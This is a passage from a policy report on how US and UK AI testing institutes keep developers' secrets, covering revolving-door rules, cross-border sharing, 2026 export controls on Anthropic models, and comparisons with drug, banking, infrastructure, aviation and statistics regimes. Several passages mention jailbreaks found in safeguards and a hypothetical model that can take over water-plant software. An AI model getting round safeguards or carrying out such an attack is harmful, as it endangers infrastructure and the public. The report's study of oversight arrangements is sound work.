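- For one year, former senior officials may not contact their old agency to seek official action on any matter.

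Nothing in this list stops a tester from joining a developer the day after leaving. Section 207 generally lets former officials advise their new employer behind the scenes. It also exempts communications that only provide scientific or technical information, if they follow procedures the agency accepts. This exemption could help a former tester warn old colleagues about a new jailbreak.

Secrecy should last longer than the job, but the Trade Secrets Act may not ensure that. It applies to a person "being an officer or employee of the United States", so someone who has left could argue that it no longer applies. Other laws cover former staff more clearly. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1832, anyone who steals a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner can face up to ten years in prison. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue a person who uses or discloses a secret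 despite a duty to protect it.

These laws protect information for as long as it stays secret. Violations are hard to prove, because a former tester can always say that a new safeguard came from general skill, and courts are reluctant to stop people from using their skills. California, where several of the largest developers are based, also refuses to enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

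The center's recruitment page also lists guest researcher arrangements. A guest paid by a university or a company may not be a federal employee, in which case sections 207 and 208 would generally not apply. The center would then have to write the same limits into the guest's agreement, and a developer should ask whether it has.

### British rules on new jobs

Britain's business appointment rules can delay a departing official's move to a new job as well as limit lobbying. Members of the Senior Civil Service, the top grades, must follow the rules for two years after leaving, and everyone below that level normally must for one year.

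Junior staff need permission to join a new employer only in certain circumstances, such as when they had official dealings with it or had access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. The second circumstance fits a tester at the UK institute almost exactly, because someone who has tested both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models knows secrets about a competitor of whichever AI company offers them a job.

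For most staff at the institute, the parent department decides whether they can take a particular job after leaving. It can approve the job, impose a waiting period, or attach conditions such as a ban on lobbying or on working on a particular subject. The most senior officials applied to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments until the government abolished it in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission, which also oversees civil service recruitment, now handles their cases, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards handles those of former ministers.

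The British rules fit the problem better than section 207 because they take account of what the person knows. But they are conditions of employment, with no criminal penalty for breaking them. A department that learns of a breach can do little beyond publicizing it, sending a written rebuke and, in a serious case, suing. The duty of confidence still applies after the job ends, as does the Official Secrets Act for the information it covers.

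It is hard to find any published decision about a staff member moving from the institute to a developer. Departments publish decisions about the most senior staff, and many of the people who run tests are probably below that level.

### Evidence from patents, securities and banks

No one appears to have measured whether AI testers favor their future employers, but economists have studied the question at other agencies. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found strong signs of favoritism among American patent examiners. Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and some later join the law firms that file applications. Compared with their decisions on other applications, examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 percent more patents to firms that later hired them.

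Examiners also seemed generous to other firms that might have hired them, such as those in places where they probably wanted to live. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Other inventors later cited these extra patents less often, which suggests that the examiners were lowering their standards and not just recognizing good applications.

Lawyers at the SEC behaved differently. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how tough each case was by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

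SEC enforcement was tougher, on average, when the lawyers on a case later left for private law firms. This is probably because firms that defend companies against the SEC want lawyers who have shown skill at pursuing such companies. However, the study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. It also can't rule out that the most aggressive lawyers were simply the most talented, and would have been tough whatever their career plans.

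*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used a large collection of public résumés to trace moves between American banks and their regulators. Moves in both directions increased when enforcement was intense. This fits the idea that banks hire regulators for their knowledge of complicated rules. It does not fit the idea that regulators trade leniency for jobs, which predicts more departures to banks when enforcement is light. The study also found that regulatory agencies lost more people to the private sector during booms, and that highly educated staff stayed for shorter periods.

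These results can all be true, because people in these jobs win over future employers in different ways. A patent examiner can please one with an approval that nobody else is likely to check, whereas an SEC lawyer shows skill publicly by winning cases. Much of an AI tester's work resembles the lawyer's, since finding a universal jailbreak in a company's best safeguard is among the best evidence of skill that a security researcher could offer an employer.

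Other parts of the work are closer to the examiner's. A tester who reads a developer's account of its internal research has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and which follow-up questions to ask. No score measures how well the tester does this, and a colleague may never notice a question the tester chose not to ask.

Secrecy makes leniency harder to detect. In June, Anthropic said that researchers from the US center had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell reported in July. The safeguards may well have been that strong, but outsiders had only the company's account of what the government's testers thought.

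### Would cooling-off periods, recusal or higher pay help?

A cooling-off period is most effective at stopping departing staff from passing on secrets. Test scores lose most of their value when a model goes on sale, and developers often redesign their safeguards within months. A wait of three to six months would therefore protect much of what a tester knows, though not a training method that a rival could still use years later. Employers in finance often pay departing staff to stay at home during such a period, and governments could do the same.

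A ban of two years or more would probably do more harm than good. Many researchers might accept a lower salary for a year or two of public service, but few would also accept being shut out of their field afterwards. The institutes would have to choose from people no developer wanted to hire. A long ban also does little to prevent leniency, since a tester can still favor a developer that is willing to wait to hire them.

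Recusal is less burdensome and works well for conflicts involving past employers. The UK institute has enough technical staff to assign OpenAI's models to people who never worked at OpenAI. The US center has fewer people, so recusal could exclude the person best qualified to test a particular model. The center could instead let former employees explain how a company works while someone else signs the findings.

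Assigning each tester to one developer at a time would also help, because fewer people would then know several companies' secrets, but fewer testers could compare models across companies.

Higher pay addresses the third risk most directly, and the banking study suggests that the current AI boom will make retention harder. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and the UK institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000. Leading developers can pay several times as much, often partly in stock. Giving 20 people at the US center an extra $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, more than half of the center's $10 million allocation, as reported by the Associated Press. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, which is a sensible request, though an odd one for a company to make on behalf of its own examiner.

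Even generous pay would not match the stock that developers offer, so many testers will keep leaving. Both institutes could at least publish yearly counts of the companies their technical staff came from and the ones they left to join, without naming individuals. This would take little effort, and researchers could eventually compare the counts with the institutes' findings, as economists did with patent examiners.

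## Can allied governments' institutes see the same data?

A developer's secrets can also leave the country legally, when one government's institute tells another what it has found. Allies have good reason to share findings, since the same models are sold in all their countries. But each transfer exposes the secrets to more people whom the developer didn't choose and who work under different secrecy laws.

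### The partnership of April 2024

On April 1, 2024, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. Neither government appears to have published the full text. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes planned to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do research together and consider exchanging staff. They also planned at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model".

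The US and UK institutes intended to share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised that they would "work seamlessly", but the British wording is more cautious. The memorandum of understanding (MOU) doesn't override an institute's contract with a developer if that contract forbids sharing. The MOU records that both governments are willing to share, but each institute still needs separate permission to do so.

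Sharing under the MOU began within three months, when the UK institute sent the US center its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to an Anthropic blog post quoted by MeriTalk. The US center didn't sign its own agreement with Anthropic until late August, so for about two months it held test results on a model from a company with which it had no testing agreement. Anthropic presumably had no objection, since it publicized the transfer itself.

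By December the institutes had jointly tested two models before release, which went well beyond one test on a public model.

### Consent, separate agreements and security agreements

The developer's consent is the simplest basis for sharing. With it, an institute can pass data on without breaching confidence under English law, and American officials face much less legal risk under the Trade Secrets Act. A company can also limit its consent. It might let the UK institute send the US government its scores but not its transcripts, or send both to the US center but not to the National Security Agency (NSA). Any such terms that developers have agreed to are in unpublished contracts.

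A developer can also sign a separate agreement with each institute and give both access to the same model, so the governments don't have to send each other the developer's data. The joint test of o1 worked this way, with each institute running its own tests. Two institutes that have tested the same version of a model can discuss it with less risk, since each already knows much of what the other could reveal.

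Governments that exchange classified information usually sign a security agreement first. Britain and the United States have had one since 1961, and Britain and Japan signed theirs in 2013. Under a typical agreement, the receiver must protect the information about as strictly as the sender does and use it only for the purpose the sender supplied it for. The receiver also needs the sender's permission to pass it to a third country, a rule known as originator control.

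Originator control protects governments better than it protects companies, because the originator is the government that sent the information. If the UK institute classifies its report on an American model and sends it to the US government, the British government decides whether the US may share it with Japan. The developer has no say unless its contract with the institute gives it one. Security agreements generally cover only information that the sender has classified, which leaves out most commercial documents.

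### A warning for Washington, then Tokyo

Suppose the UK institute is testing an American company's unreleased model with the safeguards off and finds that it can take control of software that runs water-treatment plants in Britain, the United States and Japan. The institute wants to tell the US government, then the Japanese government.

The British institute would start by asking the company for permission to warn the US government, and the company would probably agree. If the company has an agreement with the US center, the British testers need only describe the task. The center can then repeat the test with its own access to the model, without needing to see any British transcripts.

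If the company refused, the institute might still have a defense in English law, because judges don't enforce a confidence when a suitable authority needs the information to prevent serious harm. In *W v Egdell* (1990), lawyers for a man detained after killing five people hired a psychiatrist to support his case for release. The psychiatrist concluded the man was still dangerous and sent the report to the hospital without his consent. The Court of Appeal sided with the psychiatrist. An agency that protects water systems is a similar recipient to the hospital, though a short warning would be easier to defend than a full set of transcripts.

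The institute could also classify its report and send it under the 1961 agreement. The US government would then need British permission to forward it to Japan, but could probably still act on the report in ways that might hurt the institute.

The export-control directive of June 12, 2026 barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised the concern.

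The UK institute had helped test those safeguards before launch, and the directive's wording covered its British staff. No public evidence suggests that a British finding prompted the directive. Still, an institute that reports a more serious problem to the US government has to consider that it might lose access to the model.

*Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Downing Street lobbied the White House for a British exemption. When the government let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5 on June 26, it chose only American organizations, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls four days later. By late July the UK institute was testing Mythos 5 in the 43 runs that *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting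 incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examines.

Telling Japan would be harder. Britain could share its own report without asking the United States, because Britain is the originator, but it would need American permission if it had added anything from a classified American reply, such as the NSA's opinion on whether the attack would work against a real plant. Britain also couldn't use the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because Japan isn't a member.

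The company would also have less reason to consent. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025, but it isn't publicly known whether it gives the institute access to unreleased models. If Japan's testers can't use the model, they can't repeat the test from a description of the task. Britain would have to send them the detailed evidence that it could leave out of its message to Washington.

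Some of the Japanese readers might also lack clearance for a classified report, because Japan's institute is housed in a public technology agency rather than a ministry. A Japanese law that took effect in May 2025 helps by letting the government clear people to handle economic security secrets, which the country's older secrecy law mostly did not cover.

American export law can also apply to a transfer between two foreign countries (a re-export). The June 30 letter that ended the controls said re-exports of the two models no longer needed a license. So while the controls lasted, Britain might have needed an American license to let Japanese testers use the models. A plain warning about the water software would probably not have needed one.

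Washington will probably get the task and, if the company agrees, the transcripts, while Tokyo will get a warning about the software that leaves out how the model carried out the attack. The warning may be enough for Japanese water companies, which mainly need to fix their plants. It would be much less useful to a Japanese official who has to judge how dangerous the model is.

### A network that tests public models

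The institutes also have a larger forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). It was launched at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom often helped other countries set up their institutes, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

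The network changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from theirs.

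The network's known joint tests used publicly available models. The first, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. The second tested two other downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The third, in 2025, gave agents tasks from public benchmarks. It included some models with closed weights, but nothing published about it mentions an unreleased one.

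The exercises used public models, which suited their purpose because they were mainly meant to find out why testers in different countries get different results from the same model. Kenya's institute could take part without a contract with any developer. But the exercises don't show whether ten governments can keep a developer's information confidential.

The network still focuses on methods. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network met in Seoul in 2026, with the United States still listed as a member, and finished its first guidance on good practice. The guidance covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, keeping logs and getting a model to perform at its best.

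In a separate paper for the network, Canada's institute argued for "selective disclosure", in which testers explain what they tested and how, but withhold details of jailbreaks and dangerous test questions about weapons or hacking. That is a sensible default for ten governments, but it leaves out details that a partner would need to reproduce the most serious findings.

### Information laws, rivals and regulators

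Sending a document abroad lets journalists request it under a second freedom of information law. If the US center sends DSIT its test results on an American model, a journalist could argue under British law that the public interest outweighs the developer's commercial interests, an argument that Exemption 4 of the American law doesn't allow.

DSIT could rely on section 27 of the British Act, which covers confidential information from a foreign state, but that exemption also has a public-interest test. Section 41 would protect the results more firmly if it applied.

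Test results may gain protection from disclosure when a British institute shares them with a US agency. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers commercial information obtained from a "person", a term that excludes only federal agencies. A British institute's results therefore probably qualify if they count as commercial, while the same results from NIST's own testers might not. Under Executive Order 13526, officials also presume that leaking information a foreign government supplied in confidence would damage national security, which makes a British report easier to classify.

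Governments also have an interest in the success of their own AI companies. France, a member of the network, is home to Mistral, which competes with the American developers. DSIT contains both the UK institute and a unit with up to £500 million to support British AI. The US Commerce Department promotes American exports. An American developer could trust the UK institute's testers completely and still worry about how the rest of DSIT might use its data.

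In June 2025 the Commerce Department told the US center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This discourages the center from sharing some data with the EU AI Office, because proof of a serious flaw in an American model could help the office build a case for a fine. The instruction matters little for sharing with the UK institute, which is not a regulator.

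### Stops and starts in 2026

The US government's September 2026 request to keep new models from the UK institute showed the weakness of separate agreements. A developer's agreement with the UK institute is voluntary, so the US government could interrupt it just by asking. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that it applied this policy to every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organizations, and that it was working with the government to add international partners.

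Letting the country where a model was built patch its own systems first makes some sense, but the delay also postpones warnings from the UK institute, which has found many flaws in American models. The Straits Times reported that the administration dropped the request within weeks.

Cooperation on less sensitive work continued. In July the two institutes published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which put no American developer's secrets at risk. On October 13 Britain and Canada renewed their partnership. They plan to use Five Eyes channels for "sensitive reporting" and to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Intelligence channels are a reasonable choice for a dangerous finding, but they would leave out the six of the network's ten members that are outside the Five Eyes (the EU, France, Japan,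 Kenya, South Korea and Singapore).

The G7 countries have also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. Chatham House warns that the scheme would add to fears of a security gap between participating countries and everyone else.

### Sharing with the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office belongs to the network and held technical talks with the US center in 2024. No public agreement appears to let it exchange confidential developer data with the US center or the UK institute.

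Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with the "regulatory authorities" of other countries if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Neither the US center nor the UK institute is a regulator in the ordinary sense, so even if one of them signed such an arrangement, a developer could argue that Article 78 doesn't permit the exchange.

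Data could go to the EU more easily, but a developer has little reason to let the UK institute send its test results to a European Commission office that can fine it. The developer can deal with the Commission directly and control what it hands over, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access in early June 2026, but the export-control directive ended that access within days.

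The EU has since gained the power to enforce a demand for access. If Washington issued a similar directive today, the European Commission could order a developer to provide access that American law forbids.

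## How do other regulators keep companies' secrets?

Congress has given several older American agencies protections that the US center lacks. Drug regulators require companies to submit their secrets, bank supervisors work inside the companies, and aviation officials forgive some mistakes in exchange for reports of them. Two other laws protect information about critical infrastructure and data that companies supply for statistics.

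### Drugs

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what the drug contains, how the company makes it and what happened in trials. Section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to reveal a trade-secret process that the agency learned this way or to exploit it for personal gain. Congressional committees, courts hearing cases under the Act and officials in the FDA's parent department may still see it.

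The FDA keeps less secret after it approves a drug. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the agency must publish its reviewers' analysis within 30 days of approval, with the secrets blacked out. Outsiders can then check the agency's reasoning when the company has less to lose from disclosure. The US center could publish its assessments of American models on a similar timetable.

Despite the threat of prison, FDA chemist Cheng Yi Liang used an internal database to learn about drug decisions before investors did. Liang gained about $3.7 million by trading on them and received a five-year sentence in 2012 for securities fraud and false statements. Liang needed to know only the agency's likely decision, not a drug's formula. A tester who knows an unreleased AI model's scores holds a similar kind of secret.

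Drug companies submit data to the FDA because they can't sell a drug otherwise. The US center has no such power over AI developers, so it could copy the FDA's secrecy rules and still receive much less data.

### Banks

Bank examiners have the closest access of any of these regulators. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work year-round, reading internal reports and questioning managers. Examination records and related correspondence are called confidential supervisory information. Exemption 8 of the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers reports prepared by or for a bank regulator, so it protects what the examiners themselves write. Exemption 4 might not do the same for the US center's testers.

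A company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider normally loses the right to withhold it from people who sue the company. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), a bank keeps that right when it shows the advice to its supervisor. The law did not list the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a covered agency when the bureau opened in 2011. The bureau issued a rule to reassure banks, and Congress added it to the list in December 2012. An AI developer that gives the US center its lawyers' analysis of a dangerous model has no equivalent protection.

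An examiner who reveals who a bank's borrowers are can face up to a year in prison, and prosecutors can treat a leaked document as stolen government property. They did so in 2015, after a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York joined Goldman Sachs and obtained confidential documents from a former colleague still at the New York Fed. Both men pleaded guilty. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's banking regulator and later $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. Penalties that large give employers a strong reason to ask whether new hires are bringing confidential material with them.

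The break-in at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) tested banks' trust in the agency. Many banks learned of it from the press in April 2025, about two months after the OCC had discovered it, according to S&P Global. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then stopped sending the agency information electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Banking Dive reports that Citi saw no need to change because it had not been emailing classified material. Even companies that can't refuse their regulator can slow its work, and an AI developer with a voluntary agreement could stop sharing information altogether.

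The rules on supervisory information may soon loosen. In the summer of 2026, the OCC and another bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed letting banks share it with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking each time, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). The OCC would also limit heightened confidentiality to 25 years, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports. *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*, by the law firm Sidley, adds that the proposal would remove the mention of criminal penalties from the OCC's rule. The criminal statutes would stay in force.

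### Critical infrastructure

Owners of power stations and water systems worry that a report on their weak points could become a guide for attackers. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects such reports if the owner submits them voluntarily to the Department of Homeland Security and marks them with a set statement. Under section 673 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code (2024):

- The information is exempt from FOIA, and the agency doesn't have to show that it is commercial.
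- Nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the owner's written consent, provided the owner submitted it in good faith.
- Federal officials may use or disclose it only to protect infrastructure, with exceptions for criminal cases, Congress and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.
- An official who discloses it without authority can face up to a year in prison and must lose the job.

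The government may warn the public about a threat, but it must not reveal proprietary details or which company supplied the information. These rules would work for a finding that a model can take over the software that runs water plants. They would not protect the memo in which a developer reports that AI does 60 percent of its research coding, because the memo has nothing to do with infrastructure security.

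The protection also doesn't cover what a company submits in a licensing or regulatory proceeding, and an agency may use the same facts if it learns them independently. The company can't sue under the Act if officials break the rules. In 2009 a California appeals court held, in a case about Santa Clara County's maps, that the Act restricts those who receive the information, not the body that submitted it. A developer's own copy of a report would therefore get no new protection in a lawsuit.

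Companies were slow to use the program. The GAO counted only about 260 submissions by January 2006, more than three years after the law passed, and found that businesses were still unsure how the government would use their information. Security has also been a problem. The intruder who broke into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in January 2024 reportedly reached both the chemical plants' tool and a second system that holds infrastructure assessments.

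Protections that rest on an executive decision can disappear faster. Companies used to discuss threats with the government through an advisory council, which gave those discussions legal protection. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in February that officials had not confirmed whether the council's planned replacement would offer the same protection.

### Aviation

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning had not spread beyond that airline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

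FAA regulations now bar the agency from using a report made to NASA in an enforcement case, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Under a separate FAA policy, a pilot who files within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, though the FAA can still put the violation on record. A few NASA analysts see the original report and remove names and other identifying details before adding it to a public database, so a later leak would reveal little. There is no special criminal penalty for disclosure, and by NASA's count the program has taken in more than two million reports without revealing the identity of anyone who filed one.

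Secrecy and candor were not enough to prevent the collision of an Army helicopter and a passenger jet near Reagan National Airport on January 29, 2025, which killed 67 people. Investigators found years of warnings in voluntary reports and other data that the FAA had but had not acted on. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times.

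Regulators would find it harder to offer forgiveness to an AI developer. The FAA forgives individuals' honest mistakes, and it has many rules it can waive. No American law forbids a developer to let AI do most of its research, so a developer that reports doing this has no violation to excuse. It would want a promise that officials won't respond to its report with an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. A government could reasonably make that promise about a minor flaw, but hardly about one that puts many lives at risk.

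### Statistics

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) sets the strictest limit on how agencies use data. If an agency collects data only for statistics and under a pledge of confidentiality, its staff may not use the data for anything else, according to the U.S. Code. The U.S. Congress' original *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (2002) includes regulation, law enforcement and release under FOIA among the forbidden purposes. The agency can disclose identifiable data for another purpose only if the company consents, the agency's head approves and no other law forbids it.

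Knowingly breaking the pledge can bring up to five years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both. The penalty also applies to outsiders whom a statistical agency appoints as agents by contract, once they have sworn to observe the limits. The Trade Secrets Act has a lighter penalty and weaker coverage of outsiders.

An older dispute shows why companies value the limit on use. In the late 1970s the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistics office, required 27 energy companies to answer 7,200 separate requests about their operations and finances. The companies complained that the survey's real purpose was to help officials who enforce antitrust law, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1979). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear their case in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981). Justice Powell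 wrote in dissent that the department gave the companies' answers to those officials when they asked. CIPSEA would now forbid that kind of sharing for data collected under its pledge.

The same statistics office now protects at least some data in about nine out of ten of its surveys, under CIPSEA or a FOIA exemption, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Prosecutions under CIPSEA are hard to find, which may mean that staff obey it or that violations go unnoticed. Statistical agencies do make mistakes with other secrets. In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics released economic figures early several times, which could have helped some traders, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. Those figures were the bureau's own statistics, not company records.

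If a developer sent its memo about coding to a statistical agency under CIPSEA, the agency could include the memo's 60 percent figure in an industry average but could not tell the commerce secretary that this developer had reached 60 percent. Developers would welcome that rule, but it would also require an official who saw one company advancing dangerously fast to keep quiet about it.

### A protection that expires

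The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share evidence of cyberattacks with the government and with each other. It protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims for doing so, and exempts the shared information from federal and state disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Governments may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, though they may draw on it when developing new rules on the security of computer systems. The act, as codified in the U.S. Code, also leaves existing contracts and trade-secret rights intact.

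Congress gave the federal cyber information-sharing law a ten-year life so that lawmakers would have to review it. The law lapsed on October 1, 2025, was restored on November 12, and lapsed again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The next extension ran to September 30, and a stopgap funding bill then moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026. In early December, the law was still in force but had less than a week left.

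A longer renewal has support in both parties. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that industry groups asked Congress in November to extend the law through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a long extension, insisting that it also bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The expiry date, which was supposed to prompt a debate about cybersecurity, has mostly given Paul leverage in a separate argument about online speech.

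Information that companies shared while the 2015 law was in force stays protected after the law expires, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted during the first lapse. New information shared during a lapse would not have that protection. Officials cited the law as one reason for withholding the White House's AI testing framework. Because the framework dates from July 2026, when the law was in force, a new lapse would not by itself defeat that claim.

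The lapses seem to have done moderate damage. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the law made permanent, acknowledges that sharing slowed but did not collapse. A health industry group saw companies become less willing to share threat information with the government, and a software group's members consulted lawyers more often before sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of cybersecurity companies, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change", but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers.

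That pattern makes sense, because companies that already share have habits and contacts to rely on. An AI developer deciding whether to send its first acceleration data to the government would be a newcomer, and so more likely to wait. The law also concerns cyber threats and defenses, so it wouldn't cover most of that data. Daniel thinks its definitions could be read to cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to add subjects such as distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model by training on its answers.

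### The regimes side by side

As of early December 2026, the main features compare like this:

| Regime | Main feature | Who may see the data | Penalty for disclosure | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Companies must file to sell | The FDA and its department, courts, Congress | Up to 1 year in prison | Chemist traded on drug decisions |
| Banks | Constant access; legal privilege survives | Supervisors, with limited sharing | Up to 1 year for revealing borrowers; theft charges possible | OCC email breach; leak to Goldman Sachs |
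| Infrastructure | FOIA exemption and limits on use | Officials protecting infrastructure, criminal investigators, Congress | Up to 1 year and loss of job | Slow uptake; reported 2024 breach |
| Aviation | Leniency for honest reports | NASA analysts; the public sees anonymous versions | No special crime | FAA missed warnings before the 2025 collision |
| Statistics | Statistical use only | Agency staff and sworn agents | Up to 5 years and $250,000 | Earlier survey data went to antitrust officials |
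| 2015 cyber law | Shield from lawsuits and disclosure | Federal agencies, for listed purposes | No special crime | Two lapses |
| US center | Voluntary access under unpublished agreements | Center staff and other agencies' testers; Congress can demand it | Up to 1 year and loss of job, under the Trade Secrets Act | No publicly known leak |

### What a contract can copy

Developers could get several of these features without waiting for Congress. An agreement with the US center could name the people allowed to read a file, limit how they use it, and set a deletion date. It could require the center to warn the developer before passing anything to another agency, and to publish a redacted assessment soon after a model's release. It could also ban sending transcripts by email, as Citi's practice with the OCC suggests. Some of these terms may already be in the unpublished agreements.

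It is harder to promise a company that its test results won't be used to punish it. The commerce secretary could agree to keep the results from the department's export officials, but an agency that hasn't signed the agreement might not consider itself bound, and a future secretary could refuse to renew it. The agreement probably couldn't offer unlimited compensation for a leak, because federal law generally stops agencies from promising money that Congress has not provided.

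Other features need legislation. NIST can't waive the public's rights under FOIA by contract, although a promise of secrecy strengthens a claim under Exemption 4 and the CRADA statute already bans some disclosures. Only Congress can create a crime, so an outside tester who breaks an ordinary contract may face only a lawsuit. A contract with the center also can't stop a third party from suing the developer or demanding its lawyers' advice. The bank regulators' experience in 2011 and 2012 suggests that developers' lawyers would want a statute to protect that advice.

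Two existing laws might fill part of the gap. A developer could send a finding about infrastructure to the Department of Homeland Security and mark it as protected under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. CIPSEA's main rule applies to data acquired by "an agency", so NIST might itself be able to pledge to keep data confidential and use it only for statistics, though only a statistical agency or unit can appoint outside agents. Neither law would protect a complete model evaluation that officials intend to act on.

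Congress could also require companies to report information while limiting how governments use it, as it did in the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Under that law, governments generally can't regulate or punish a company using information that comes only from its report, according to PolicyRisk. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule that would put the reporting duty into effect, and the White House was still reviewing the rule in November 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how companies respond.

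### Six companies are not four thousand banks

Most of these regimes cover so many companies that anonymized information can be hard to trace to any one of them. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, and the OCC's 2026 proposal would let trade associations publish combined figures from anonymized supervisory information. Only about half a dozen companies develop the most advanced AI models, and their executives know a good deal about one another, so similar figures about AI developers could be easier to trace to a particular company.

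Suppose three developers report that AI does 60, 45 and 30 percent of their research coding, and an agency publishes the average, 45 percent. The first developer can use its own figure to work out that the other two average 37.5. If the first two share their figures with each other, they can calculate the third's exactly. If a fourth developer then joined, nothing else changed and the agency published a new average of 50, it would reveal the newcomer's figure. The four figures would have to add up to 200 and the original three add up to 135, so the fourth is 65.

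Statistical agencies withhold a total when too few companies contribute to it or when one company dominates it. With six developers, that rule could leave little to publish. An agency could release a range instead, but one wide enough to hide each company's figure might give the public almost no information. Removing names, as NASA does, wouldn't work either, because a detailed description of an unreleased model would usually identify its maker.

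AI data also goes out of date much faster. The FDA's target for a standard drug review is ten months, whereas the government gets a covered AI model for up to 30 days under the June 2026 order. The OCC's proposed 25-year limit would outlast the commercial value of almost any test score, but perhaps not the danger posed by a biological transcript, so one secrecy period can't suit both.

The Energy Information Administration can publish figures on American oil stocks every week because companies fill in the same form each time and report in barrels, a unit that doesn't change. But "research coding" has no fixed meaning, and a developer that reorganizes its work around AI agents may be measuring something different six months later.

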